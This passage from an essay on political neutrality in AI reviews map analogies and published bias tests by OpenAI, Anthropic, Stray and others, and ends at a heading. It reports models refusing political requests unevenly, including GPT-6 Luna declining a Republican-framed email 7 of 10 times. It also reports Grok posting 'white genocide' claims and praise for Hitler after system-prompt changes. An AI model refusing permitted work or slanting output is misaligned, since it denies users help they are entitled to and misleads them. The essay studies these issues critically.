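Categorization risk comes from sorting things into groups. Two maps of mpox infections in American states in 2022 use the same data, but one makes the outbreak look much more serious because the maps use different cutoffs for a very high rate. Kukla's best example is a map of Detroit with a dot for each resident, coloured by race. It shows a stark division between Black and white neighbourhoods along 8 Mile Road. But it follows the US census in counting Arab and Middle Eastern residents as white, so readers can't see where they live.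 Kukla doesn't consider this a flaw, because finer categories would have made the division between Black and white neighbourhoods less clear.

Simplification risk comes from leaving things out. Kukla used census data to map where people from a rapidly gentrifying part of Washington, D.C., went to work, to show why campaigners wanted bike lanes to the west and south-west. The map did this well, but it didn't show the elderly Black residents who travel within the area to long-standing churches, or the former residents who drive back in from the suburbs to attend them. The bike lanes would disrupt parking the churches need. Kukla wanted to map both kinds of movement, but the census data covered only trips between home and work, which make up about a quarter of vehicle trips in the United States.

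These examples are convincing evidence that an accurate map can mislead, but weaker evidence that every choice in making a map is a value judgement. Kukla acknowledges that nobody knows whether the Detroit mapmakers thought about the census categories at all, and the churchgoers were missing from the Washington map even though its maker wanted to include them. In both cases the mapmakers inherited earlier decisions about what data to collect and how to classify it, much as a summary can inherit the pathologists' decisions.

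Kukla also argues that a map may mislead people more if it looks neutral. Plain design and simple statistics make readers feel they are seeing the facts directly, so they are less likely to ask what the mapmaker left out. Kukla contrasts such maps with a 2008 map by the geographer Mei-Po Kwan. Its green lines show a Muslim woman's movements through her city after September 11, and its red patches show where she felt unsafe. Few people would mistake this map for a complete picture of the city.

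The same may be true of a summary in the flat tone of an encyclopedia. The idea is plausible, since people tend to discount a leaflet from a campaign group, but Kukla supports it with examples, not measurements. The fluoride experiment doesn't settle the question either, because it had no openly partisan version for comparison. And a summary that states its politics in the first line can still get the figures wrong.

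### If the user states a purpose

Kukla quotes the political scientist James Scott, who wrote that we may find a map's purpose noble or offensive, but "the map itself either serves or fails to serve its intended use". This suggests a serious objection to premise 4. Once a user has stated a purpose, choosing a projection or writing a summary seems technical, and any value judgement lies in the purpose. *Maps, narratives, and abstraction* (2008), a post on undsoc.org, similarly treats a map's usefulness as dependent on its purpose, so one way of drawing a map may suit a military planner or a public health official better than another way.

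The objection is correct about Mercator's projection. If a sailor wants every constant compass course to be a straight line at the correct angle, only this projection will do, apart from resized, rotated or mirrored copies. A mathematician would derive the same formulas whether or not they approved of the voyage. Some requests for text are just as clear. If a user wants every payment date in a contract, in order, a model can list them without making a value judgement.

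Even a nautical chart involves more than choosing a projection. Suppose one ship reported a rock a century ago and nobody has found it since. Marking a rock that isn't there sends other ships on detours, and leaving out a real one could sink a ship and kill its crew. The sailor's purpose clearly favours a low threshold for marking rocks, but it doesn't settle how many needless detours are worth making to avoid one wreck. Chartmakers can mark the rock "ED", for "existence doubtful", which takes up hardly any space and is the kind of hedge Betz recommends, but they still have to decide how doubtful a report can be before they leave it off.

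The objection is much weaker when one output has to serve several purposes. Suppose a search engine has room for one more sentence in an overview of raw milk. Most readers are curious about its taste and nutrients. A few are pregnant and most need to know that raw milk can carry *Listeria*, a bacterium that can cause miscarriage. The company could find out how many readers have each purpose, but that wouldn't settle whether a small benefit to many people outweighs protecting a few from a serious harm. Most people would easily decide to include the warning, but that decision is still a value judgement.

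Jeffrey's laboratory avoided this problem by giving the physician and the vet the same number. A summary can sometimes do something similar by stating its conditions, as in "if you are pregnant, the main concern is infection". Betz points out that such a statement doesn't commit its author to the values in the "if" clause. But a short overview has room for only a few of the possible conditions, so someone still has to choose among them.

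Often the user states no purpose. A request to "summarise the main points" might come from someone deciding how to vote or someone studying for an exam. The model can prompt the user for a purpose or infer one from the conversation. That inference is a factual judgement, but it may be wrong, and as Rudner argued, how much confidence to require before acting on it depends on how bad a mistake would be. Agreeing to serve a stated purpose can also be a value judgement. A user might want a one-sided summary to frighten a relative out of having an operation, and a developer must decide whether the model should help.

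Not every choice made without a purpose is a value judgement. If one summary is better than another for every purpose someone might reasonably have, preferring it doesn't require judging which purpose matters most. Most of the plain errors in the broadcasters' study of AI assistants were of this kind. For example, hardly anyone who asks who the pope is wants the previous pope's name.

### Origin, content, treatment and effect

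The argument from maps is strongest against neutrality in origin, the absence of any value judgement in producing an output. Summarising a contested debate for a varied audience usually involves judging which facts matter or which mistakes are worse, and adding probabilities or hedges doesn't remove the need to select. But some outputs can be neutral in origin, such as a list of payment dates. A summary that leaves out a minority view because of an unnoticed software fault can also be neutral in origin in one respect, but it is still a bad summary, so neutrality in origin isn't always a merit.

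Counting every decision behind a model, including the decision that it was worth building, would make every AI output value-laden, but Rudner thought this kind of argument too weak. It would also make a printed multiplication table value-laden, because somebody thought children should learn to multiply, and the term would then no longer distinguish a slanted summary from a sum.

The argument does little to undermine neutrality in content, which means stating no value judgement. The people behind the 1990 tumour count had to make difficult decisions about risk, but "the experts counted this many tumours" is a statement of fact. Words that both describe and evaluate, such as "cruel", pose a different threat to neutrality in content, which Betz mentions but leaves aside. Philosophers call the ideas behind these words thick concepts. A model can often replace such a word with a plainer description,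 but in a dispute over whether a killing was a murder, one side may see avoiding the word as a refusal to tell the truth.

A model can also be neutral in its treatment of each side, since it can apply the same rule to all of them even if its developer chose the rule for moral reasons. A pathologist who calls every doubtful slide cancerous treats all the slides alike. But the developer has to say exactly what the rule is. Using the same formula for every claim is a different rule from using the same threshold, since one formula produced thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9 in the patient's records. A model can follow either rule consistently, but usually not both.

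The argument establishes least about neutrality in effect, which means giving no side an advantage, because how a text was made doesn't determine how it affects readers. A summary that took many value judgements to write could leave average opinion unchanged, and a plain list of figures could change it a great deal. Researchers can test whether a text is neutral in effect for a given group of readers, question and baseline. No summary is likely to pass for every group and every question, but if neutrality is a matter of degree, as the philosopher Joseph Raz thought, a developer can still try to come close. Coming close isn't always desirable, because if the evidence strongly favours one side, an accurate summary should change the minds of some readers who believed the other.

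## Definitions and tests of neutrality used for AI models

Fisher and colleagues think AI can't be completely neutral about politics. They share Raz's view that neutrality comes in degrees, and they describe eight ways for developers to get closer to it.

### Why complete neutrality might be impossible

One theoretical reason Fisher and colleagues give is that the idea of neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility. This rules out neutrality in origin but not neutrality in treatment, as in the example of Denmark and Norway. They partly accept this, since they mention an alternative view that some kinds of neutrality may be possible if we admit that they rest on tolerance.

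The point that moderate views are also a position is a good objection to a model that answers every question with a moderate opinion. But a model can instead describe what people on the left, in the centre and on the right think about a tax without recommending any of their views, and then it takes no position on the political spectrum.

The claim that silence favours the stronger side depends on the baseline. Suppose two candidates ask a model to draft a speech, and only one can afford a speechwriter. If the model refuses both, the richer candidate has a bigger advantage than if the model had helped both. But that advantage is no bigger than it would be if the model didn't exist.

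Their last theoretical reason is that nobody can fully check whether something is neutral, because its effects are uncertain and its maker's intentions are hidden. But something can be neutral even if nobody can confirm it. The point about effects is also too pessimistic, since the fluoridation experiment measured how far short overviews shifted average opinion. Hidden intentions are mainly a problem for tests of neutrality in origin.

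The researchers give two technical reasons, biased training and the role of chance in each reply, but neither shows that every reply is slanted. Their conclusion about biased training is also milder than "impossible", since they write that removing bias completely "remains an unsolved research challenge".

### Eight approximations

Fisher and colleagues rate their eight approximations of neutrality on five criteria: usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness to every viewpoint, and the user's control over what information they get. By their ratings, each approximation fails at least one criterion.

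| Approximation | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Usefulness, user control |
| Avoidance | The model gives related information instead of an answer | Clarity, user control |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents every reasonable view | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | The model's slanted answers carry a label | Safety, fairness |
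| Uniform neutrality | The model answers alike whoever is asking | User control |
| Reflective neutrality | The model adopts the user's own leaning | Safety, fairness |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's leanings | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | Models with different leanings are all available | Safety, clarity |

Avoidance is the least familiar of these. A model practising it might answer a question about how much of the budget should go to schools by saying that schools serve students aged 5 to 18.

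The ratings in the table are the researchers' judgements, and nobody has proved that an approximation must fail one of the five criteria, even though the table resembles the trade-offs between map projections. A skilled writer, for example, might present several views clearly. But two of the approximations, uniform neutrality and reflective neutrality, strictly conflict. If a socialist and a conservative both ask whether rent control works, they get the same answer under uniform neutrality, but under reflective neutrality one answer leans left and the other leans right. A developer has to choose between the two however good the model is.

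Reflective neutrality means telling people what they already believe. It is neutral in that the same rule applies to every user, but Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that it could reinforce people's biases.

They also tested several models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 3.3. They first decided that models should answer questions about voting and universal human rights directly, refuse harmful requests, and give several viewpoints on matters of political opinion. GPT-4o then labelled the answers, including its own. By these labels, GPT-4o gave several viewpoints on 99.3 percent of the opinion questions, while Llama took a side without disclosing it on 8.1 percent and R1 did so on 20.8 percent.

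Claude was the most cautious model. It gave several viewpoints on 68.8 percent of the questions about universal rights, which counted against it because the researchers wanted a direct answer. Under a rule that models should always present several views, the same result would have counted in its favour. The researchers describe their desired answers as subjective. GPT-4o graded its own answers and scored best, which raises a concern about possible bias. Two people checked 15 answers from each set of questions, with 75 percent agreement.

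### Maximum equal approval

In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) argues against defining a neutral answer as one that leaves people's opinions unchanged. A developer could train a model to have no effect on how people intend to vote, but the model would then have to withhold good arguments, or even lie, whenever the truth might change someone's mind. Stray cites an experiment in which conversations with several models made people up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden. He says this shift alone doesn't show bias, because it matters whether good or misleading arguments persuaded people.

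Stray proposes a different standard, maximum equal approval. For any controversial question, researchers would show people on each side an answer and ask whether it fairly includes their view, among others. The best answer is the one that the same percentage of people on each side approve, with that percentage as high as possible. He presents this as a way to quantify Wikipedia's neutrality policy, which aims for all the major participants in a dispute to agree that an article presents their views accurately.

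Suppose a model can give four answers about a proposed tax, and a survey finds these invented approval rates:

| Answer | Supporters of the tax | Opponents of the tax | People who reject all taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 30% | 5% |
| B | 55% | 55% | 10% |
| C | 70% | 60% | 10% |
| D | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Among the first two groups, answer A is the supporters' favourite, but most opponents think it is unfair to them. Answers B and D each have equal approval from both groups, and B's is higher, so B is best by Stray's definition. But C has more approval than B from both groups, and it seems perverse to reject it because supporters like it slightly more than opponents do. Stray also describes the best answer as the one with the highest approval that all sides can reach at the same time. If this means comparing each answer's lowest approval rate, C is best, with 60 percent. This version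 seems better because it never selects an answer that every side likes less than an available alternative.

Now suppose that people who reject all taxes count as a third side. Answer D then wins under either version of the rule because it is the only answer that more than a tenth of that side approve of, even though 80 percent of the other two groups find it unfair. So who counts as a side can determine which answer is neutral.

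Stray thinks choosing which groups to count is perhaps the most challenging part of the proposal. He suggests counting a group if many people hold its position, or perhaps if its position has consequences for many people. Software can also find groups by looking at who agrees with whom. He estimates that researchers may be able to consider only three to five groups in practice, and warns that people could manipulate the result by making a fringe view look popular. Minorities that are counted get a lot of influence, because each group's approval counts equally whatever its size. In the consultation about a cycle lane, the 5 residents who would lose disabled access would have as much influence over the summary as the 70 supporters.

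Approval may also be low whatever a model writes. Psychologists have found that on very divisive topics, even careful, balanced news stories look biased to people on both sides, a pattern they call the hostile media effect. Stray collected three answers from a small Llama model on whether the war in Gaza was a genocide, and he expects the one with arguments on both sides to do best. He guesses that even the best possible answer might get only 20 percent approval from each side, but it would take a survey to find out.

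Stray writes that AI systems "can't and shouldn't be value-free", and he bases his definition of neutrality on the equal dignity of people who disagree. The definition therefore rests on a value and doesn't require anyone to avoid value judgements, so the argument from maps isn't an objection to it.

### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

AI companies have published tests that are cheaper to run than surveys. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes one meant to resemble ordinary use of ChatGPT. OpenAI's researchers chose 100 topics from the platforms of the main American parties and from cultural debates, and wrote five questions about each. One question is neutral, two lean mildly left or right, and two are emotionally charged. On immigration, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged liberal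 question contains the phrase "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one includes the claim that the country "is being invaded".

The model under test answers each question, and another model, GPT-5 thinking, grades the answers for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's political view, beyond disagreeing about facts
- amplifying the slant of the user's question
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
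- emphasising one side when there are several legitimate views and the user didn't ask for just one
- declining to discuss a political question without a good reason

The grader lists and scores the problems of each kind, then gives the answer an overall score from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias. As with the combined scores for map projections, the overall score depends on how much weight each kind of error gets.

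Bias scores for OpenAI's older models reached 0.107 (GPT-4o) and 0.138 (o3), and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. The models showed little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions, and moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal questions had a larger effect than charged conservative ones.

OpenAI's researchers also wrote reference answers to illustrate the objectivity they wanted, and even these score above zero. Either the grader gives unbiased answers nonzero scores, or the researchers couldn't write answers that fully meet their own standard. In both cases, models should be compared with the reference answers' score instead of zero. If the reference answers averaged 0.05, for instance, a model that improved from 0.10 to 0.07 would have reduced its score by 30 percent but removed 60 percent of the bias it could realistically remove.

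OpenAI applied the same method to real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The figure is low partly because most of those responses have nothing to do with politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75 percent of American conversations on its Claude app touched on politics, public policy or social issues. If the same proportion holds for ChatGPT, the estimate allows for bias in up to about one in 575 political responses. That is still rare, but many of these conversations are probably about practical matters, such as how to use government services, which leave less room for slant.

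### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that compares a model's responses to 1,350 pairs of opposite requests, covering 150 topics and nine types of task. One pair is about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Some requests are for persuasive essays, stories or jokes, and others are for research that supports a position. Anthropic published the test while the Trump administration was intensifying a campaign against "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025).

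The model answers each request separately, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the pair on three measures. Even-handedness, the main one, is whether both answers are helpful and similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The second measure is whether the answers acknowledge opposing perspectives, and the third is whether the model refuses either request.

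Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94. Anthropic considers these four roughly equal. GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 scored 66. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing perspectives most often, in 46 percent of its answers, compared with 35 percent for Sonnet 4.5, 34 for Grok 4 and 31 for Llama 4. Llama 4 refused the most requests, 9 percent, compared with 5 percent for Opus 4.1, 3 percent for Sonnet 4.5 and almost none for Grok 4.

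Even-handedness is a form of neutrality in treatment. A model that writes two equally good but completely one-sided essays on opposite sides of an issue can get full marks for even-handedness while scoring zero for opposing perspectives. A student who asks for a persuasive essay may not want counterarguments in every paragraph, so it is unclear whether a higher score for opposing perspectives is always better.

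The overall score also doesn't show which side got the worse answers. If a model gives conservatives the worse answer in 5 percent of pairs and liberals in none, it scores 95 percent. A model that divides the same number of worse answers evenly between the two sides gets the same score, although only the first model has a political lean.

Anthropic chose how strict its grader would be. It points out that models would rarely pass if both answers had to use words like "although" in the same place. If the answers only had to be about the same length, the grader would miss a difference in how persuasive they were. Readers therefore need the grading instructions to interpret a score of 95 percent, and Anthropic has published them with the prompts.

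Anthropic has kept using the method. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives even-handedness scores of 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described it as slightly more even-handed on political prompts than Opus 5. The following month, Anthropic reported 99 percent for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), published by The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run website. The site found no number of pairs, grader or margin of error for that result on the five Anthropic pages it checked. If Anthropic used 1,350 pairs again, 99 percent would mean about 14 uneven pairs, compared with about 68 at 95 percent.

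The Stochastic Parrot also ran its own small test with 36 pairs of mirror-image requests. One grader, Qwen3.8-27B, judged Sonnet 5.5 even-handed on all 36 pairs and Haiku 5.5 on 34. Another, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged each model even-handed on 35. These results fit Anthropic's claim but can't confirm it, because a model that is even-handed 90 percent of the time would have a fair chance of passing at least 35 of the 36 pairs.

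OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna declined the Republican version of a request for an email involving a neighbour in 7 of 10 attempts, and the Democratic version in 1 of 10. Because a model's replies vary by chance, a test that tries each request only once could easily miss a difference like this, or show a difference that doesn't exist.

### Which side's arguments a model gives

In June 2026 the Washington Post published a test of how six models answer political questions. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that the newspaper recorded whether each answer contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones or both. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers and only right-leaning ones in a single answer. For example, it supported higher taxes on the wealthy and a single-payer healthcare system. Claude Opus 4.8 gave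 only left-leaning arguments in 43 percent of its answers and both sides in 57 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93 percent of its answers.

The other three models were DeepSeek V4 Pro (70 percent only left-leaning), Grok 4.3 (40 percent) and Arya (50 percent). Arya's result is surprising because its developer, the social network Gab, says it built the model with "Christian values and conservative principles".

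The test seems to have been small. If every model answered the same number of questions, these percentages could come from as few as 30, with each answer worth about three percentage points. The gap between Claude and Grok could then be a single answer, but the gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is far too large to be one answer. The categories are also coarse, because an answer with five arguments for one side and one for the other presumably counts as giving both sides.

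### Slant as readers see it

In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth, used readers' judgements to test neutrality. They showed more than 10,000 Americans how 24 models had answered 30 political questions and asked which way the answers leaned. On 18 of the questions, readers thought nearly all of the models leaned left. Readers saw the most slant in OpenAI's models and the least in Google's. They saw less slant when the researchers instructed the models to be neutral.

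Both Democrats and Republicans thought the models leaned left, although Republicans saw a stronger lean. Their agreement suggests that the slant was in the text, because the hostile media effect (partisans' tendency to see coverage as biased against their own side) would alone have led Democrats to see a lean to the right. But perceived slant isn't the same as error, since readers may see a lean in any answer whose conclusion they associate with one party, even if the evidence supports it.

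### Different tests, different properties

| Test | What the model receives | What counts as neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher and colleagues | Questions of several kinds | The kind of answer the researchers chose for that kind of question |
| OpenAI | Questions with five different slants | An answer with none of five kinds of bias |
| Anthropic (even-handedness) | Two opposite requests | Equally good help with both |
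| Washington Post | A political question | Arguments from both sides |
| Stanford and Dartmouth | A political question | An answer that readers don't find slanted |
| Stray (proposed) | A controversial question | High and equal approval from each side |

A developer's models can do well on one of these tests and poorly on another. The next table compares results from Anthropic's test and the newspaper's for the four developers that had models in both. The two tests covered different model versions for every developer, so part of each difference in results may come from changes to the models.

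| Developer | Even-handedness on paired prompts (2025) | Answers with only left-leaning arguments (Washington Post, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 40% (Grok 4.3) |
| Anthropic | 95% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 43% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 80% (GPT-5.5) |

The four developers rank in the same order on both tests, so the tests are somewhat related. But Google and Anthropic are two points apart in the first column and 36 in the second. Differences between model versions don't easily explain Anthropic's result, because Claude Opus 4.7, released shortly before the version the newspaper tested, scored 95 percent for even-handedness.

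The two results are compatible. Suppose one user asks a model for an essay in favour of the death penalty, and another asks for an essay against it. The model writes two equally good essays and passes Anthropic's test. A third user asks whether the death penalty is a good idea, and the model fails the newspaper's test because it gives only arguments against it. The model is fair to people who already know which side they want to argue for, but it pushes undecided people towards opposing the death penalty.

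OpenAI's results are harder to reconcile with the newspaper's, because one-sided coverage is one of the five kinds of bias in OpenAI's own test. The GPT-5 models did well on that test, but GPT-5.5 gave one-sided answers to most of the newspaper's questions. The newer model may have been more slanted, or the newspaper's questions may have invited a verdict more often than OpenAI's did. System prompts could also matter. Anthropic tested Claude with its app's system prompt and GPT-5 without one, and found that system prompts can appreciably change how even-handed a model is.

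Which test is more relevant depends on what people ask. Before the 2026 midterm elections, only about 0.01 percent of American conversations with Claude included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for, and Anthropic observed more questions about topics such as candidates' positions. Direct questions like the newspaper's therefore seem unusual. But Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 10 percent of American conversations on Election Day touched on politics, and that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding in lower-profile contests, such as elections for judges. Voters in those contests often have little other information, so a slanted answer could matter more there than in a famous race.

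### Models as graders

The tests by Fisher and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic all use a model to grade answers, including the model's own. Anthropic did the most to check for problems, by having other models grade some of the same answers. On even-handedness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92 percent of pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94 percent. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed only 85 percent of the time.

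These agreement rates are less impressive than they look, because most pairs pass. The six models' average score for even-handedness was 89.5 percent, and two graders who each passed that share of pairs at random would agree about 81 percent of the time (0.895² + 0.105² ≈ 0.81). The observed 92 percent is about 11 points higher. Agreement also doesn't establish accuracy, since two graders can overlook the same kind of slant.

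According to an appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had requested. Such an answer might say only that the issue was complex and that people had different perspectives. GPT-5 also passed some pairs in which one side's answer was noticeably more persuasive. Claude failed both kinds of pair, and the graders differed most on Llama 4. So Llama 4's low score of 66 percent partly reflects Claude's stricter standard of even-handedness. That standard seems to me a better reading of the instructions, which require similar depth, but a reader who sees only the final percentage can't tell that the graders disagreed about it.

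### Tests written for American politics

Anthropic's test focuses on current American politics, and Fisher and colleagues also wrote their questions for the United States. OpenAI's test began with American English, though OpenAI says early results suggest that the same kinds of bias appear elsewhere. Even if models show the same kinds of bias everywhere, the political sides and the open questions vary between countries.

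In the newspaper's test, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both produced arguments against the death penalty. The Decoder contrasts these answers with decades of Gallup polls in which most Americans supported the death penalty. But every member of the European Union has abolished it, so an answer that looks left-wing in Texas may look ordinary in France. Support for publicly funded healthcare may also look left-wing in Texas but ordinary in Britain, where Conservative governments have run such a system for decades.

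Some disputes don't fit a left–right scale. Stray cites research by Emillie de Keulenaar in which models gave different answers about which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to, depending on whether the question was in Armenian or Azerbaijani. The tests that compare Democratic and Republican views wouldn't detect this. Neither would the quizzes that Brookings, an American research institute, gave seven chatbots, because they place people on a partisan scale. OpenAI also objects that multiple-choice quizzes cover only a narrow part of what people use chatbots for.

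### False balance

When the evidence strongly favours one side, treating both sides equally can mislead readers. Critics of journalism call this false balance, and Fisher and colleagues call it "both-sidesism". The Decoder raises the same worry about the newspaper's test, since some right-leaning positions in it conflict with scientific consensus or human rights.

Anthropic's test could reward false balance. Its grader checks for similar strength of evidence in both answers, which is reasonable if the evidence is evenly divided. But suppose one user asks for research showing that childhood vaccines cause autism, and another asks for research showing that they don't. An accurate model will give much stronger evidence in the second answer, and will fail the pair. If a tenth of the pairs were like this, an accurate model could score no more than about 90 percent, and a score of 99 percent would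 suggest false balance. Such pairs may be rare in Anthropic's test, which is about politically contentious topics, but an accurate model could reach 99 percent only if they made up no more than about 1 percent of the test.

OpenAI tries to avoid the problem by penalising one-sided coverage only where there are several "legitimate" viewpoints. Anthropic wants Claude to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. These exceptions are sensible, but somebody has to decide when a question is settled, and by Rudner's argument that decision is partly a value judgement.

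Stray thinks it would be tiresome for a model to hedge about the Earth's shape in every conversation, but that it should include the best arguments for a flat Earth if the user believes in one. This needn't produce false balance, because Stray's survey question is whether an answer fairly includes someone's view, not whether it agrees with them. A model could explain accurately why some people believe the Earth is flat and then explain why they are wrong. Some believers might still approve of the first part, and the rest of the answer might persuade them.

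Separating facts from values also helps. Whether human activity causes climate change is a factual question with a well-supported answer, but whether a country should tax carbon also depends on how people weigh costs now against harm later. A model can answer the factual question directly and present several views on the tax. This would avoid much of the false balance that worries critics, as long as those views don't rely on false claims about what causes climate change.

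Some moral questions may deserve a direct answer too. When the newspaper asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, only Gemini 3.1 Pro offered an argument in favour, saying that conquest could strengthen the economy. By the newspaper's measure, a response that gives arguments from both sides is more balanced. Fisher and colleagues, however, wanted models to answer questions about universal human rights directly, and counted presenting several viewpoints as a departure from the right answer. More evidence wouldn't settle which approach is better for a question about conquest, so test designers must decide which moral questions are still open.

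## Who chooses what an AI model leaves out or stresses

Test designers decide only how to mark an answer that other people have already shaped. Suppose a tenant asks a city housing office's chatbot whether rent control works. Three of the reply's four sentences are about landlords who sell their properties or stop building, and one is about tenants who can afford to stay in their homes. At least seven groups of people could have contributed to that three-to-one split, possibly without any of them intending it.

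| Group | What they can change | Whether they know they are choosing | Who can see the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who select training text | Which arguments the model meets, and how often | They know they are choosing text, but are seldom thinking about rent control | Some of the developer's staff |
| Raters | Which kinds of answer training rewards | They know they are judging single answers, but not what pattern these add up to | The developer's staff |
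| Authors of the model specification | The default way to handle a disputed question | Yes | Anyone, if the developer publishes it |
| Writers of the system prompt | Instructions for every conversation in a product | Yes | Anyone, if the developer publishes it |
| The housing office | Extra instructions, blocked topics, documents for the model to consult | Partly | Its own staff and contractors |
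| The tenant | The wording of the question and any request for a viewpoint | Partly | The tenant |
| The state | What companies may offer, and what the state itself buys | Yes | Anyone, if the rules and contracts are public |

### Training text and raters

Outsiders know least about the training text. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, quotes OpenAI's description of GPT-5's training data as public information from the internet and information from partners, users, trainers and researchers. That description would fit almost any model, and it is too vague to show whether economists' papers on rent control outnumber tenants' accounts of it. Engineers who filter this text are probably thinking about quality rather than housing, but a rule that favours long, well-edited documents may still favour economists over tenants.

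Hickok, who works on AI policy at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, also argues that models only reflect patterns in their training text and have no way to determine what is factual. This is too strong, because a model that can search the web can look up a vacancy rate, and one that writes proofs in Lean can check whether they are valid. Her point holds better for emphasis, because a model can't look up how many sentences the tenants deserve.

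Raters compare or score a model's answers, and developers now give much of this work to other models. In one test OpenAI describes, a model grades whether replies comply with the company's specification, using a short rubric that a person writes or checks. In the example, a developer has told a chatbot to answer everything with a single haiku, and a user asks for three to choose from. Under the rubric, the chatbot should still give only one. OpenAI found that rubrics made the grading more accurate, even though the specification should be enough to settle this case. A rubric for the rent control question would be much harder to write, because its author would have to decide how much space each side should get.

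Developers also choose which traits to reward. Anthropic rewards Claude for answers that don't identify it as conservative or liberal. The Decoder, in *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions*, objects that these answers can include respect for "the importance of traditional values and institutions", and concludes that Anthropic is aligning Claude with current US political demands. The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic published its method during the government's campaign against "woke AI". But the quoted sentence, from Anthropic's list of traits, also mentions more progressive viewpoints, so it is weak evidence of a lean to the right.

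### Model specifications

A model specification is a developer's written account of how its model should behave. OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the document and trains models to respect its limits, companies that build products on those models direct their own applications within those limits, and users direct the work.

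The rules in OpenAI's Model Spec have different ranks. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that only the Spec itself can contain "root" instructions, which nobody else can override. Users can override user-level principles by explicitly telling the model to. Guidelines are weaker still, and a model may set one aside if the context suggests it should.

Objectivity is only a default for OpenAI's models. *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026) reports that users and developers can explicitly request a particular viewpoint, but that the model shouldn't adopt one based on a guess about what the user would like. OpenAI has therefore chosen uniform neutrality over reflective neutrality.

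Mowshowitz reports that the new edition also has several pages on using a person's history to adapt replies, which may make this default hard for a model to follow. If a model remembers that a user is a landlord, it can explain a landlord's legal duties, but it shouldn't quietly leave out the case for tenants.

The document also leaves a lot undecided. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's five values (faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty, human agency and care) frequently conflict. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach readers or models what to do in hard cases. 林 reports that OpenAI concedes its models don't yet fully comply. The document can require an objective answer about rent control and still let whoever trains the model decide what counts as objective.

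Anthropic describes how Claude should behave in a document it calls a constitution. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should by default give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral wording and keep its opinions on heated issues to itself. Companies that build on Claude can adjust these defaults. Anthropic also says that it may give Claude further guidelines on particular subjects, such as medical advice, and that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution's ideals.

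In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany welcomes the constitution as a contribution to transparency in a field where secrecy is normal. He notes that Anthropic even published the rule that its own interests generally take precedence over those of users and operators, which is uncomfortable for the company. Publishing such a rule doesn't make it fair, but it lets people object to it.

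### System prompts, deployers and users

A change to a system prompt takes effect in the next conversation, without retraining. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and started publishing Grok's prompts. In July the published version included an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and the line about biased media that Humphreys mentions. xAI deleted the first instruction within days, after Grok posted praise for Hitler. It later traced those posts to other, outdated instructions, so readers of the published prompt may well have blamed the wrong instruction.

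According to KnowTechie, Anthropic's system prompt for Claude includes instructions not to offer "unsolicited political opinions" and to represent a range of perspectives.

The housing office can then add its own instructions. Suppose it tells the chatbot to answer from a folder of leaflets, most of which its planning department wrote to promote new building. The reply would probably stress housing supply, whatever OpenAI or Anthropic wrote about balance. The employee who uploaded the folder may have seen the upload as a technical chore, and the tenant would have no reason to suspect the folder exists.

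The tenant's wording also affects what the model leaves out or stresses, as OpenAI found with its emotionally charged questions. A tenant who asks why rent control fails makes the model more likely to include the three sentences about landlords.

### Chinese content rules

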